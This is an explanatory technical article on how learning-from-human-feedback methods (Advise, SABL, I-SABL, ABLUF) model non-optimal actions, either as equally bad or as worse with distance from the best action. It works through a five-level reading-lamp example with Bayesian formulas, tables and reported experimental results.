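# Equally bad or bad by degrees: how learning from human feedback models non-optimal actions

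## The question and the terms it needs

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning that uses people's reactions to a system's behaviour in place of a hand-written statement of its goal. It covers robots and simple agents that people train with praise and criticism, and language models that companies train on people's judgements of their answers. Any such method needs an assumption about the actions the person did not want. For example, suppose a lamp has five brightness levels, from 1 (dimmest) to 5 (brightest), and its user cannot set the level directly but can press "good", press "bad" or do nothing. The user sits down to read, the lamp goes to level 1, and the user presses "bad". Level 1 is presumably wrong, but what should the lamp's software conclude about levels 2 to 5?

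The answer depends on how the learner models non-optimal actions, meaning any action other than the best one. A uniform model treats them all as equally bad, so "bad" at level 1 counts against level 1 without favoring any of the other four over the rest. A graded model treats actions as worse the farther they are from the best one, so the same feedback also counts against level 2, which is almost as dim as level 1, and makes the brighter levels more likely to be best. He, Chen and An (2020) posed the question in roughly these words in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, objecting that earlier methods gave every suboptimal action the same expected reward.

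### The lamp as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. The definitions here follow *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A state is the situation in which the learner has to choose, such as the user reading or watching a film. An action is something the learner can do in that state, here setting the lamp to one of the five levels. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, such as "level 4 for reading, level 2 for films". A reward is a number that scores one action in one state, which for the lamp is the user's comfort over the next hour.

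Actions also affect which state comes next, so the action with the best immediate reward may not bring the most reward overall. Suppose the user reads for an hour and then watches a film for an hour, and the lamp picks a level at the start of each. While the user reads, levels 1 to 5 bring rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7. But level 5 tires the eyes, so the best setting for the film then brings a reward of only 3, compared with 6 after any other level. Choosing level 4 for reading therefore allows the highest total over the two hours, 12 compared with 10 for level 5.

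Two quantities capture this. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V⋆(s) is the largest of these values in state s, the total that the best action secures. For the reading state, Q⋆ comes to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 10 for levels 1 to 5, and V⋆ is 12. (In longer tasks researchers often multiply each later reward by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. The lamp's two-hour evening can do without one.)

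The value gap is the difference between the two:

Δ(s, a) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a)

The standard name for this quantity, which Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) use in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, is the "suboptimality gap". For the five levels, the gap is 6, 4, 2, 0 and 2. It can never be negative, because V⋆ is a maximum. They also show that it is a natural unit of badness, because for any learning algorithm the expected total reward forgone over time equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it took. A lamp that uses level 1 on three evenings and level 3 on two, and always lights the film optimally, has forgone 3 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 22.

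The advantage is a similar quantity, but it compares an action with what the learner's current policy would achieve on average, while the value gap compares it with the best action. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write the advantage as Q − V, with both terms computed for the current policy. If the lamp currently picks its reading level at random and then lights the film well, its average is 9.2. Level 3 is better than that average, with an advantage of +0.8, but is still a mistake, with a value gap of 2.

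Action distance is how far apart two actions lie on their own scale, and it doesn't depend on rewards. Levels 1 to 5 are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1 steps from level 4. In this lamp, each step away from level 4 happens to add 2 to the gap, so the two measures agree, but they need not. If tired eyes spoilt the film completely, the gap at level 5 would rise from 2 to 5, making level 5 a worse choice than level 2 even though it is nearer to level 4.

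### The two assumptions as formulas

Write λ(s) for the preferred action, the one the trainer wants in state s, and R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a. Assume for now that the trainer wants the action that really is best. The uniform assumption is

R(s, a) = h if a = λ(s), and R(s, a) = l for every other a, with h > l.

The graded assumption is

R(s, a) = g(d(a, λ(s))), where d is a distance and g a decreasing function.

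In a task that ends after one choice, expected reward and Q⋆ are equal. In a longer task, Q⋆ should replace R. The reading lamp fits the graded formula exactly, with g(d) = 12 − 2d, where d is the number of steps from level 4. The closest uniform description assigns 12 to level 4 and 8.5, the average of the rest, to each of the others. This overstates the value of level 1 by 2.5 and understates the values of levels 3 and 5 by 1.5 each.

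If the distance d is the value gap, the graded formula for value is true by definition, because Q⋆ is V⋆ minus the gap. The formula can be false only if d is something else, such as action distance. Under the uniform formula, all gaps above zero are the same size, which can be false whatever d is.

One practical advantage of the uniform assumption is that it needs no scale. If the lamp offered five colours instead of five brightness levels, a designer using a graded model would first have to decide whether green is closer to blue or to yellow, and could get this wrong. An on/off lamp has only one non-optimal action, so there is nothing to grade.

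### From a button press to a belief

The lamp never observes the user's comfort. It observes presses. To get from one to the other its software needs a feedback model, an assumption about how likely each kind of feedback is, given the action taken and the preferred action. Bayes' rule then turns a press into a revised belief:

P(k | f, a) = P(f | a, k) × P(k) / Z

Here k is a candidate for the preferred level, f is the feedback and a is the level the lamp showed. P(k) is the prior, the belief before the press. P(f | a, k) is the likelihood, which the feedback model supplies. Z is the number that makes the five results add up to 1. With five levels, the calculation takes a minute by hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same rule with whole reward functions as the candidates, and point out that the exact calculation is then often intractable.

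The lamp initially assigns a 20% probability to each level being the one the user prefers, and the user always presses one of the two buttons. Under the uniform feedback model, the user presses "bad" 90% of the time at any wrong level and 10% of the time, by mistake, at the preferred level. Under the graded model, the user presses "bad" 10% of the time at the preferred level and 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time at one, two, three and four steps away. After a single press at level 1, the lamp assigns the following probabilities to each level.

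| Feedback at level 1 | Feedback model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | uniform | 3% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| "bad" | graded | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| "good" | uniform | 69% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| "good" | graded | 36% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 4% |

So praise, like criticism, has a different effect under each model. Under the uniform model, a single "good" is nearly enough to identify the right level, while "bad" does little more than rule out one level. Under the graded model, either press changes the probabilities across the whole scale.

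Both the uniform and the graded model can go wrong when they don't match how the person gives feedback, which is usually called misspecification. Suppose a user wants level 2 and presses "bad" at everything else. After two presses of "bad" at level 1, a lamp with the graded model puts about 5% probability on level 2 and 49% on level 5, while a lamp with the uniform model still puts 25% on level 2. If an easygoing user wants level 4 but presses "good" at level 3 because it is near enough, the uniform model immediately puts 69% on level 3, and the graded model puts less there.

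A user may also give no feedback, which adds a third probability to the feedback model. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that silence can count as tacit agreement. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, some trainers use a lack of feedback to mark an action as correct or incorrect. A lamp that ignored the evenings without a press would lose that information.

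### Value, praise and penalty

So far, "graded" has described both the true value of an action and the probability that the trainer praises it. It can also describe the penalty the learner receives for choosing the action. Whoever designs the learner's training or decision rule sets this penalty.

Changing the penalty can change what the lamp does even when the probabilities it assigns to the levels stay the same. In the graded row after "bad", level 5 has a probability of 36% and level 4 has 28%. If every miss loses one point, the lamp should choose level 5, the most likely level. If a miss loses one point per step, level 4 is better, with an expected loss of 0.92 points against 1.20 for level 5.

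Something similar happens when a system learns by imitation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe behavioural cloning, which learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions by classification or regression. Classification treats the five brightness levels as unrelated labels, whereas regression treats brightness as a number. A simple count of classification errors penalises every wrong label equally. The squared error usually used in regression penalises an error of three steps nine times as much as an error of one.

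Value, praise and penalty can each be graded while the other two are not. Three lamps show it, all with level 4 as the right answer:

| What is graded | Reward lost at levels 1 to 5 | Chance of "good" at levels 1 to 5 | Penalty at levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 6, 4, 2, 0, 2 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 90%, 10% | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Praise only | 6, 6, 6, 0, 6 | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 70% | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
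| Penalty only | 6, 6, 6, 0, 6 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 90%, 10% | 9, 4, 1, 0, 1 |

The top row shows the reader from before, whose comfort falls off step by step but who chooses to praise only the exact level. The middle row shows a photographer who has set her camera for level 4. Any other level ruins the picture, but she cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart by eye, so she often praises level 3 or 5. In the bottom row, she uses a light meter and judges strictly, and the grading by degrees comes entirely from the designer's choice to train the lamp with squared error.

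A designer who sees praise fall off with distance therefore cannot conclude that value also falls off. The photographer's presses look just like those of someone whose comfort declines gradually on either side of level 4.

### Four kinds of feedback

Buttons are only one way for a person to tell a learner something. Four kinds recur in the literature:

- A rating judges a single action. It may be a bare "good" or "bad" or, as in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), a score on a longer scale.
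- A correction improves on what the system has just done, as when the user nudges the lamp from level 1 to level 3.
- A demonstration shows the behaviour the person wants, as when the user sets the lamp to level 4 by hand.
- A comparison picks the better of two behaviours, such as an hour at level 1 and an hour at level 2.

Jeon and colleagues treat all four as choices from a set of options. The person may see the options, such as the two hours in a comparison, or only have them in mind, such as all the levels the user could have demonstrated.

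Some of these kinds of feedback are more useful than others for choosing between a uniform and a graded model. A demonstration of level 4 shows which action the user prefers, but not how the other four compare with each other. A comparison between levels 1 and 2 is more informative when the user wants level 4. The user should choose each about equally often if both are equally bad, but should usually choose level 2 if badness grows with distance. A uniform model of value also gives no reason for the nudge from level 1 to level 3, since a user who wants level 4 would gain nothing by moving the lamp from one wrong level to another.

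## Models that treat every non-optimal action alike

The algorithms Advise and SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) both use Bayes' rule to learn from "good" and "bad" feedback, and both assume the uniform model. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced Advise in 2013. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduced SABL in 2014.

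Most earlier methods turned a person's reaction into a number, such as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and gave it to the learner as extra reward. Both algorithms instead treat the reaction as evidence about which policy the person has in mind.

### Counting labels in Advise

The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that if trainers never made mistakes, a learner could keep the action they confirmed and discard those they rejected. Advise allows for mistakes with a single parameter, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy.

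Suppose an action has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the labels together had probability C^u × (1 − C)^v. If it is not optimal, the two exponents change places. Advise starts both possibilities at 50%, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(optimal) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u]

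Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves only the net count n = u − v:

P(optimal) = C^n / [C^n + (1 − C)^n]

With C = 0.9, one "right" label makes the action 90% likely to be optimal, and a second raises this to 99%. Five "right" and four "wrong" labels also give 90%, because the formula assumes that each label goes wrong independently. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the probability stays at 50% whatever the trainer presses.

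This formula lets any number of actions be optimal, so a label affects only the action it was attached to. For their experiments Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind for each state. If that action is a, then every "right" on another action must be an error, and the probability becomes

P(a is best) ∝ C^(n of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of n over all other actions)

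where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula looks as if the labels on other actions matter in some complicated way, but they don't. Dividing by (1 − C) raised to the sum of n over all actions, which is the same number for every candidate, leaves

P(a is best) ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^(n of a)

Each action therefore has a weight that depends only on its own labels, and its probability is its share of the total weight. With C = 0.9, each "right" label beyond the number of "wrong" labels multiplies the action's weight by nine.

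### Praise at levels 2 and 4

Suppose the reading lamp shows level 2 once and level 4 once, and the user presses "good" both times. The starting probabilities and the 10% error rate are the same as before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net "good" presses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Probability, if exactly one level is best | 5% | 43% | 5% | 43% | 5% |
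| Probability, if several levels may be optimal | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Level 3 lies between the two praised levels, yet it ends up exactly as unlikely as levels 1 and 5. (A model in which praise falls off with distance would make level 3 the favourite after the same two presses.) The reason is that a uniform feedback model assigns a press the same probability under every candidate except the level on show. If k and m are any two other levels, that common factor cancels:

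P(k | f, a) / P(m | f, a) = P(k) / P(m)

So feedback on one action provides no evidence about which of the other actions is better. Praise at level 2 lowers the probabilities of levels 1, 3 and 5 in equal proportion, and criticism would raise them in equal proportion. A thousand presses at levels 2 and 4 would still leave the other three tied. Only a prior that already favoured level 3, or feedback on those levels themselves, could separate them.

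Advise has one other way to tell non-optimal actions apart, through the ordinary reinforcement learner it works alongside. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the long-run reward of each action. Drawing samples from these distributions and counting how often each action scores highest gives a second set of probabilities. Advise multiplies the two sets and rescales. If the lamp's own experience of reward put 40% on level 3 and 15% on each other level, the product would put 12% on level 3 and 4% each on levels 1 and 5. The difference between those levels comes entirely from the reward rather than from the presses.

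### Silence in SABL and I-SABL

Advise ignores any action that draws no label, while SABL learns from silence as well. In the model that Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, set out, the trainer first judges whether the action matches her target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε, the error rate. She then decides whether to react at all. After an action she takes to be correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺. After one she takes to be incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ⁻. Three feedback probabilities follow:

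| Feedback | If the action is the preferred one | If it is any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The right-hand column is the uniform assumption. It has one entry per row, however many wrong actions there are and however much they differ.

In the praise row, dividing the first entry by the second cancels μ⁺, so praise favours the preferred action by (1 − ε) to ε regardless of how often the trainer stays silent. Criticism counts against it by the same ratio. SABL with ε = 0.1 therefore treats an explicit press exactly as Advise does with C = 0.9, and gives the same 43% and 5% for the lamp.

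The strategy parameters matter when the user is silent. Suppose the lamp shows level 1, the user does nothing, and all five levels were equally likely to be right beforehand. If the user mostly praises and seldom criticises (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), silence has a probability of 18% at the right level and 82% at a wrong one, so the probability that level 1 is right falls from 20% to 5%. If she mostly criticises (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1), silence raises it to 53%. If the two parameters are equal, silence leaves the probabilities unchanged.

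After each action, SABL multiplies the probability of every candidate by the matching entry in the table, rescales the results to add up to 1, and takes the most likely action next time. It counts only the last press for each action, so a trainer can correct a mistake.

SABL needs the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. I-SABL, the "inferring" version, estimates the trainer's strategy from her record. It does this by expectation maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two steps until nothing changes. Given its current guess at the policy, it works out how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the feedback so far. It then chooses, for each state, the action with the highest score

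α × (praises − criticisms) + β × (silences)

where all three counts refer to that action alone. The weight α contains the factor ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β averages, over the possible strategies, the logarithm of the ratio between the two entries in the silence row. It comes out negative when the record suggests a trainer who mostly praises and positive when it suggests one who mostly criticises. For a trainer known to have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, one silence would count as about 0.7 of a criticism.

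A wrong assumption about silence can slow learning or prevent it. In a simulated maze of 15 by 15 squares, where the trainer mostly praised, SABL with the correct strategy took 65 steps on average to identify the intended policy, I-SABL, which had to infer the strategy, took 69, and SABL with equal parameters took 153. When SABL assumed a trainer who mostly criticised, it failed to learn the policy in most runs.

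### Advise with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, on a 5-by-5 grid, the player had to eat two food pellets and avoid one ghost. In Frogger, on a 4-by-4 grid, a frog had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. Winning either game earned 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each time step subtracted 1. The teacher was a program that used a list of optimal actions written by hand, so the researchers could set how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct.

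They compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numbers. Reward shaping adds the number to the game's own reward. Action biasing adds it to an action's estimated value when the learner is choosing what to do. Control sharing sometimes picks the action with the best feedback instead. The scores below cover 300 games, with Pac-Man first and Frogger second. They are fractions of the maximum possible reward, measured from what Bayesian Q-learning earned without a teacher, so a negative score means the learner earned less with the teacher than without one.

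| Method | All actions labelled, all labels correct | All labelled, 55% correct | 10% labelled, all correct | 50% labelled, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77, 0.45 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58, 0.16 | −0.33, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.25, 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54, 0.11 | −0.47, 0.00 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.17, 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34, 0.07 | −2.87, −0.32 | 0.01, 0.02 | −0.18, 0.01 |

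The published table swaps the settings for the two middle conditions. It prints those for rare labels under "Reduced Consistency" and those for unreliable labels under "Reduced Frequency", and Griffith and colleagues repeat this in a shorter version of the paper. Their text pairs them the other way round and attributes the worst result, −2.87, to unreliable labels, so the headings are right.

Advise scored best in six of the eight comparisons, with its clearest advantage in the ideal case. When labels were barely better than chance, it did about as well as a learner with no teacher, while all three rivals did worse than that in Pac-Man. Advise held up because at C = 0.55 a net "right" label multiplies an action's weight by only 1.2, so the learner relies mostly on its own experience.

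However, the test favored Advise. The program's mistakes were random and independent, as the formula assumes, and Advise had an estimate of how often they occurred. The researchers tuned the other methods only for perfect labels and kept those settings for the harder cases.

Still, the other methods' need for tuning is an argument for Advise. They require choosing the size of the converted reward and the rates at which the teacher's influence grows and fades. In Pac-Man, a converted reward of 1,000 helped action biasing when 80% of labels were correct but pushed it far below the baseline when 55% were. Reward shaping could also get stuck in endless loops when labels were rare or wrong. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to a 6-by-6 grid with four cars and kept all the settings the same, Advise still learned faster than the baseline, while the other three methods made almost no difference.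 One reviewer, in NeurIPS's *Policy Shaping* reviews, considered Advise's single parameter the paper's strongest point.

The assumed consistency, C, can still be wrong. When the true consistency was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted nearly all the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games. But Griffith and colleagues warn that too high a value can also lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. At C = 1, a single mistaken "wrong" label rules out the best action until another label cancels it, which may then take a long time.

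Later work therefore estimates C from the labels. If the learner knows that a trainer is always wrong, it can learn as much from that trainer as from one who is always right. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) estimates C separately for each of several trainers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), eight simulated trainers ranged in consistency from 0.2 to 0.9, and estimating C clearly beat fixing it at 0.8.

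Some states in the two games had several equally good actions, which contradicts the assumption of a single best one. Griffith and colleagues broke these ties by adding a reward of −10 to all but one of the optimal actions. The teacher's label "wrong" then applied to both a move 10 points worse than the best one and a move into the ghost, which costs 500 points and forfeits the 500 for winning. Advise counted the two labels identically but still learned well, since its aim was to find the one best action.

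### People as trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with human trainers over the internet. Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The policy was fully correct when the dog ran the right way for all 12 points.

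SABL was compared with two learners that treat feedback as a number. Both score a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and take the action with the highest average. When an action gets no feedback, one learner leaves it out of the average and the other counts it as 0. The first study had 126 participants, of whom 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numeric learners, and it needed fewer actions on average to do so.

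In a second study, 26 of 43 participants finished a session. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Loftin and colleagues attribute SABL's drop from the first study to the second study's larger share of people with dog-training experience, who tended to reward good moves and ignore bad ones. SABL ran with equal silence parameters, so it learned nothing when participants gave no feedback. Across the two studies, participants mostly praised and seldom criticised in 125 of 227 sessions, and mostly criticised and seldom praised in 6.

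Loftin and colleagues estimated that people pressed the wrong button an average of 8.5% of the time in these two studies and 3.4% in a later one with paid participants, counting only the moves that drew a reaction. An error rate of 10%, as for the lamp, therefore seems cautious for a task this simple.

These results favour treating feedback as a message over treating it as a reward to be averaged, but they cannot show whether non-optimal actions are equally bad in general. In the dog's task they were, because the rat got into the field whichever of the three wrong directions the dog took. A uniform model is therefore correct for that task, and the numeric learners had no differences in badness to learn.

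### Degrees of belief and degrees of correctness

Loftin and colleagues state that under their model one action is never more "correct" than another, only "more likely to be the correct action". The 43% for level 2 of the lamp is a degree of belief that level 2 is the level the user wants. It does not mean that level 2 is 43% right or nine times as comfortable as level 3.

A numeric learner's average can be read as a degree of correctness, and it can favor a different action than SABL does. Suppose the right move has earned nine rewards and one mistaken punishment, while a wrong move has earned a single mistaken reward. The averages are 0.8 and 1.0, so the numeric learner picks the wrong move. SABL uses the net counts, 8 and 1, and gives the right move a probability close to 1.

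Stronger reactions can fit into the same scheme. If a trainer can say "good" or "Great!", a numeric learner would give the second a higher value. Loftin and colleagues suggest that their model could instead treat it as a sign that she is surer, because she is less likely to say "Great!" by mistake. Several rewards for one move would count in the same way, since several mistakes in a row are improbable. (They doubt that the strength of a reaction tracks the value of an action at all, and in their own studies they allowed only one level of each.)

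One NeurIPS reviewer of Advise doubted the distinction, objecting that subtracting the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones turns labels into values after all. Griffith and colleagues replied that the count is used only to estimate how likely an action is to be optimal, and never enters the learner's estimates of reward. The lamp example shows how much these two kinds of estimate can differ as labels accumulate.

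Suppose the user wants level 4 for reading and finds level 3 nearly as good. She presses "good" 90% of the time at level 4 and 70% of the time at level 3. After ten evenings at each, the typical net counts are 8 and 4, and level 4 is 9^4, or 6,561, times as likely as level 3 to be the preferred level. After twenty evenings at each, it is about 43 million times as likely. The ratio has grown only because there is more evidence, since level 3 is just as comfortable as before and its value gap is still 2.

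### An action that is nearly as good as the best

Treating all non-optimal actions alike does no harm when the learner only has to find the best action and has tried every action often enough. The lamp settles on level 4 even though it never learned how close level 3 came. Treating them alike does do harm in two other situations.

Treating every non-optimal action alike can cause a problem when the best action is unavailable. A strict user who wants the lamp at level 4 presses "bad" as often at level 3 as at level 1. If the lamp later can't go above level 3 because it has to save power, its record gives it no reason to prefer level 3, with a gap of 2, to level 1, with a gap of 6.

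The other case is when the trainer praises the near miss before the learner has tried anything better. As with the easygoing user earlier, one "good" at level 3 makes that level the clear favourite, so SABL, which always takes the most likely action, shows it again. If the user praises level 3 seven times in ten, there is a 57% chance after that first "good" that "good" stays ahead of "bad" forever and the lamp never tries level 4.

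Animal trainers praise near misses on purpose. Another reviewer of Advise described teaching a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for going near the chain, then for touching it and finally only for pulling it, and asked how Advise would handle such feedback. Griffith and colleagues answered that these labels would steer exploration towards the right area, and that the learner would rely on its own experience of reward once the labels stopped. That works for Advise because it has a reward to learn from, but SABL learns only from the trainer's feedback.

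The same reviewer thought the assumption that people know only one optimal action was too strong. The authors defended it as a way to get more out of each label, because approving one action then also counts as rejecting all the others. If a trainer did approve several actions, those actions would still become more likely than the rest, but more slowly.

Evidence suggests that human trainers do approve several actions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge recorded Pac-Man moves, and used the version of Advise that allows any number of optimal actions, with C set to 0.7. They compared the volunteers with a program that knew one winning policy and rejected every departure from it. Learners trained on the volunteers' labels averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 for the program's labels and 426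 and 354 with no teacher. The program had rejected moves that belonged to other winning policies, and a person might well approve those moves.

The meaning of "correct" also depended on the instructions. Cederborg and colleagues told some volunteers to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, and "bad" whenever it could have done better. Their labels led to averages of 447 and 371, about the same as the program's. Other volunteers were told to press "correct" for any reasonably good move and "bad" only for a serious mistake, and their labels led to averages of 459 and 410. The instructions also told each group how Pac-Man would interpret silence, so strictness may not explain the whole difference. But a learner that interprets the second group's "correct" as "the best action" is misinterpreting the label.

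## A model in which praise falls off with distance from the best action

He and colleagues designed ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback) for trainers who praise near misses as well as the best action. Like Advise and SABL, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to infer which action the trainer prefers, but it assumes that praise becomes rarer, and criticism more common, the farther an action is from the preferred one.

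### The complaint about earlier methods

He and colleagues object that earlier work overlooks the trainer's own uncertainty. In poker, a bad play sometimes wins a large pot, so an onlooker may praise it, criticise the best play or not know how to react. He and colleagues also object that earlier methods assume the same expected reward for every non-optimal action.

The complaint about equal rewards fits Advise and SABL, though not quite as worded. In each algorithm's feedback model, the probability of each kind of feedback is the same for all non-optimal actions, but the model doesn't assign rewards to those actions.

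The complaint does not apply to methods that treat feedback as a number. *APPLE* (2021), which uses people's ratings to tune a robot's navigation system, describes two of them. TAMER treats a rating as the value of an action, and COACH treats it as an advantage. In both methods, two wrong actions can end up with different numbers. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* lists TAMER, COACH and policy shaping as the three representative methods in the field.

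Two buttons, "good" and "bad", are enough to distinguish between non-optimal actions. Suppose a user praises level 3 of the reading lamp seven times in ten and level 1 once in ten, and presses "bad" the rest of the time. If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, the averages are +0.4 and −0.8. UCB (upper confidence bound), a method that He and colleagues compare with ABLUF, works from such averages, so one of their baselines already distinguishes between non-optimal actions.

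These averages treat each action separately. Even if the lamp is praised at levels 2 and 4, it has no average for level 3 until it tries that level. ABLUF links the actions by assuming in advance how feedback depends on an action's distance from the best one.

### Praise, criticism and silence

Let d be the number of steps between the action taken and the preferred action. ABLUF's feedback model is built on a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

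G(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

P(praise) = μ⁺ × G(d)

P(criticism) = μ⁻ × [1 − (1 − ε) × G(d)]

P(silence) = 1 − P(praise) − P(criticism)

The width σ sets how fast praise falls off. At a distance of one width, praise is 61% as likely as at the preferred action, and at two widths it is 14% as likely. The parameter μ⁺ is the highest probability of praise, which the trainer reaches at the preferred action. Similarly, μ⁻ is the highest probability of criticism, which the trainer approaches far away from it. The constant ε, set to 0.01 in the experiments, keeps criticism of the preferred action from being impossible. (In SABL, the same letters stand for the probabilities of staying silent.)

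In their introduction, He and colleagues mistakenly write that praise becomes more likely as an action gets farther from the best one. In their formulas, and in their later explanation of them, praise becomes less likely with distance.

For a width of 1 and a trainer who reacts to most actions, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ both 0.9, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Feedback | Preferred level | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away |
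|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 90% | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| Criticism | 1% | 36% | 78% | 89% |
| Silence | 9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The probability of silence is almost constant here because the trainer is as ready to praise as to criticise. For a user who mostly praises, with μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1, it is 10% at the preferred level, 41% one step away and 79% two steps away. If that user is silent at level 1, the lamp should assign a 3% probability to level 1 being the preferred level, 13% to level 2 and between 26% and 29% to each of the other three. For a comparable user, SABL assigned 5% to level 1 and divided the rest equally among the other four.

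He and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it is simple, allows for uncertain trainers, and has a single best action in each state. They also wanted actions equally far from the best to lose a similar amount of the trainer's approval. But a symmetrical curve cannot represent a user who minds one step too bright much more than one step too dim, as someone whose eyes tire at level 5 might. He and colleagues mention other curves, such as the logistic and the Cauchy, but leave them for future work.

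### Praise at levels 2 and 4 again

Suppose, as before, that the lamp has shown level 2 once and level 4 once, that the user pressed "good" both times, and that all five levels were equally likely beforehand. If level k is the preferred one, the two presses together have a probability proportional to

exp(−(2 − k)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(4 − k)² / 2σ²)

The two squares add up to 2(k − 3)² + 2. The constant is the same for every candidate and drops out, as does μ⁺, which leaves

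P(k | both presses) ∝ exp(−(k − 3)² / σ²)

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model (Advise or SABL) | 5% | 43% | 5% | 43% | 5% |
| ABLUF with width 1 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |

Level 3, which the user has never seen, is now the most likely level. When all the feedback is praise, the most likely level is the one nearest the average of the praised levels, because it has the smallest sum of squared distances to them. This holds for any width. The width affects how much more likely that level is than the others, but ABLUF always shows the most likely level, so the width changes its behaviour only once the record includes criticism or silence.

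After one "bad" at level 1, the level most likely to be best is 5, the farthest away. If the user presses "bad" there too, the next choice is level 3, halfway between. ABLUF therefore uses the order of the levels to narrow its search, whereas SABL, after the same two presses, rates the three remaining levels equally likely.

### What the width changes

The next table gives the probabilities after two different records of feedback, for four widths.

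| Feedback | Width | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" at levels 2 and 4 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "good" at levels 2 and 4 | 1 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |
| "good" at levels 2 and 4 | 3 | 16% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| "good" at levels 2 and 4 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| "bad" at level 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
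| "bad" at level 1 | 1 | 0% | 12% | 27% | 30% | 31% |
| "bad" at level 1 | 3 | 1% | 5% | 16% | 31% | 47% |
| "bad" at level 1 | 100 | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |

When the width is very large, the trainer is about as likely to praise one level as another, so the lamp learns almost nothing from the feedback.

As the width approaches zero, the feedback probabilities approach those of a uniform model, in which the trainer praises only the preferred action and criticises all the others equally often. So after a "bad" at level 1, the lamp with width 0.1 treats levels 2 to 5 alike.

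With a width of 0.1, though, ABLUF behaves very differently from Advise and SABL after the two praises. Those algorithms always give mistaken praise some minimum probability, but ABLUF does not. The two praises have a probability of about e^−200 if the user wants level 2 or 4, and about e^−100 if the user wants level 3. Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio matters in Bayes' rule, so level 3 gets almost all of the posterior probability.

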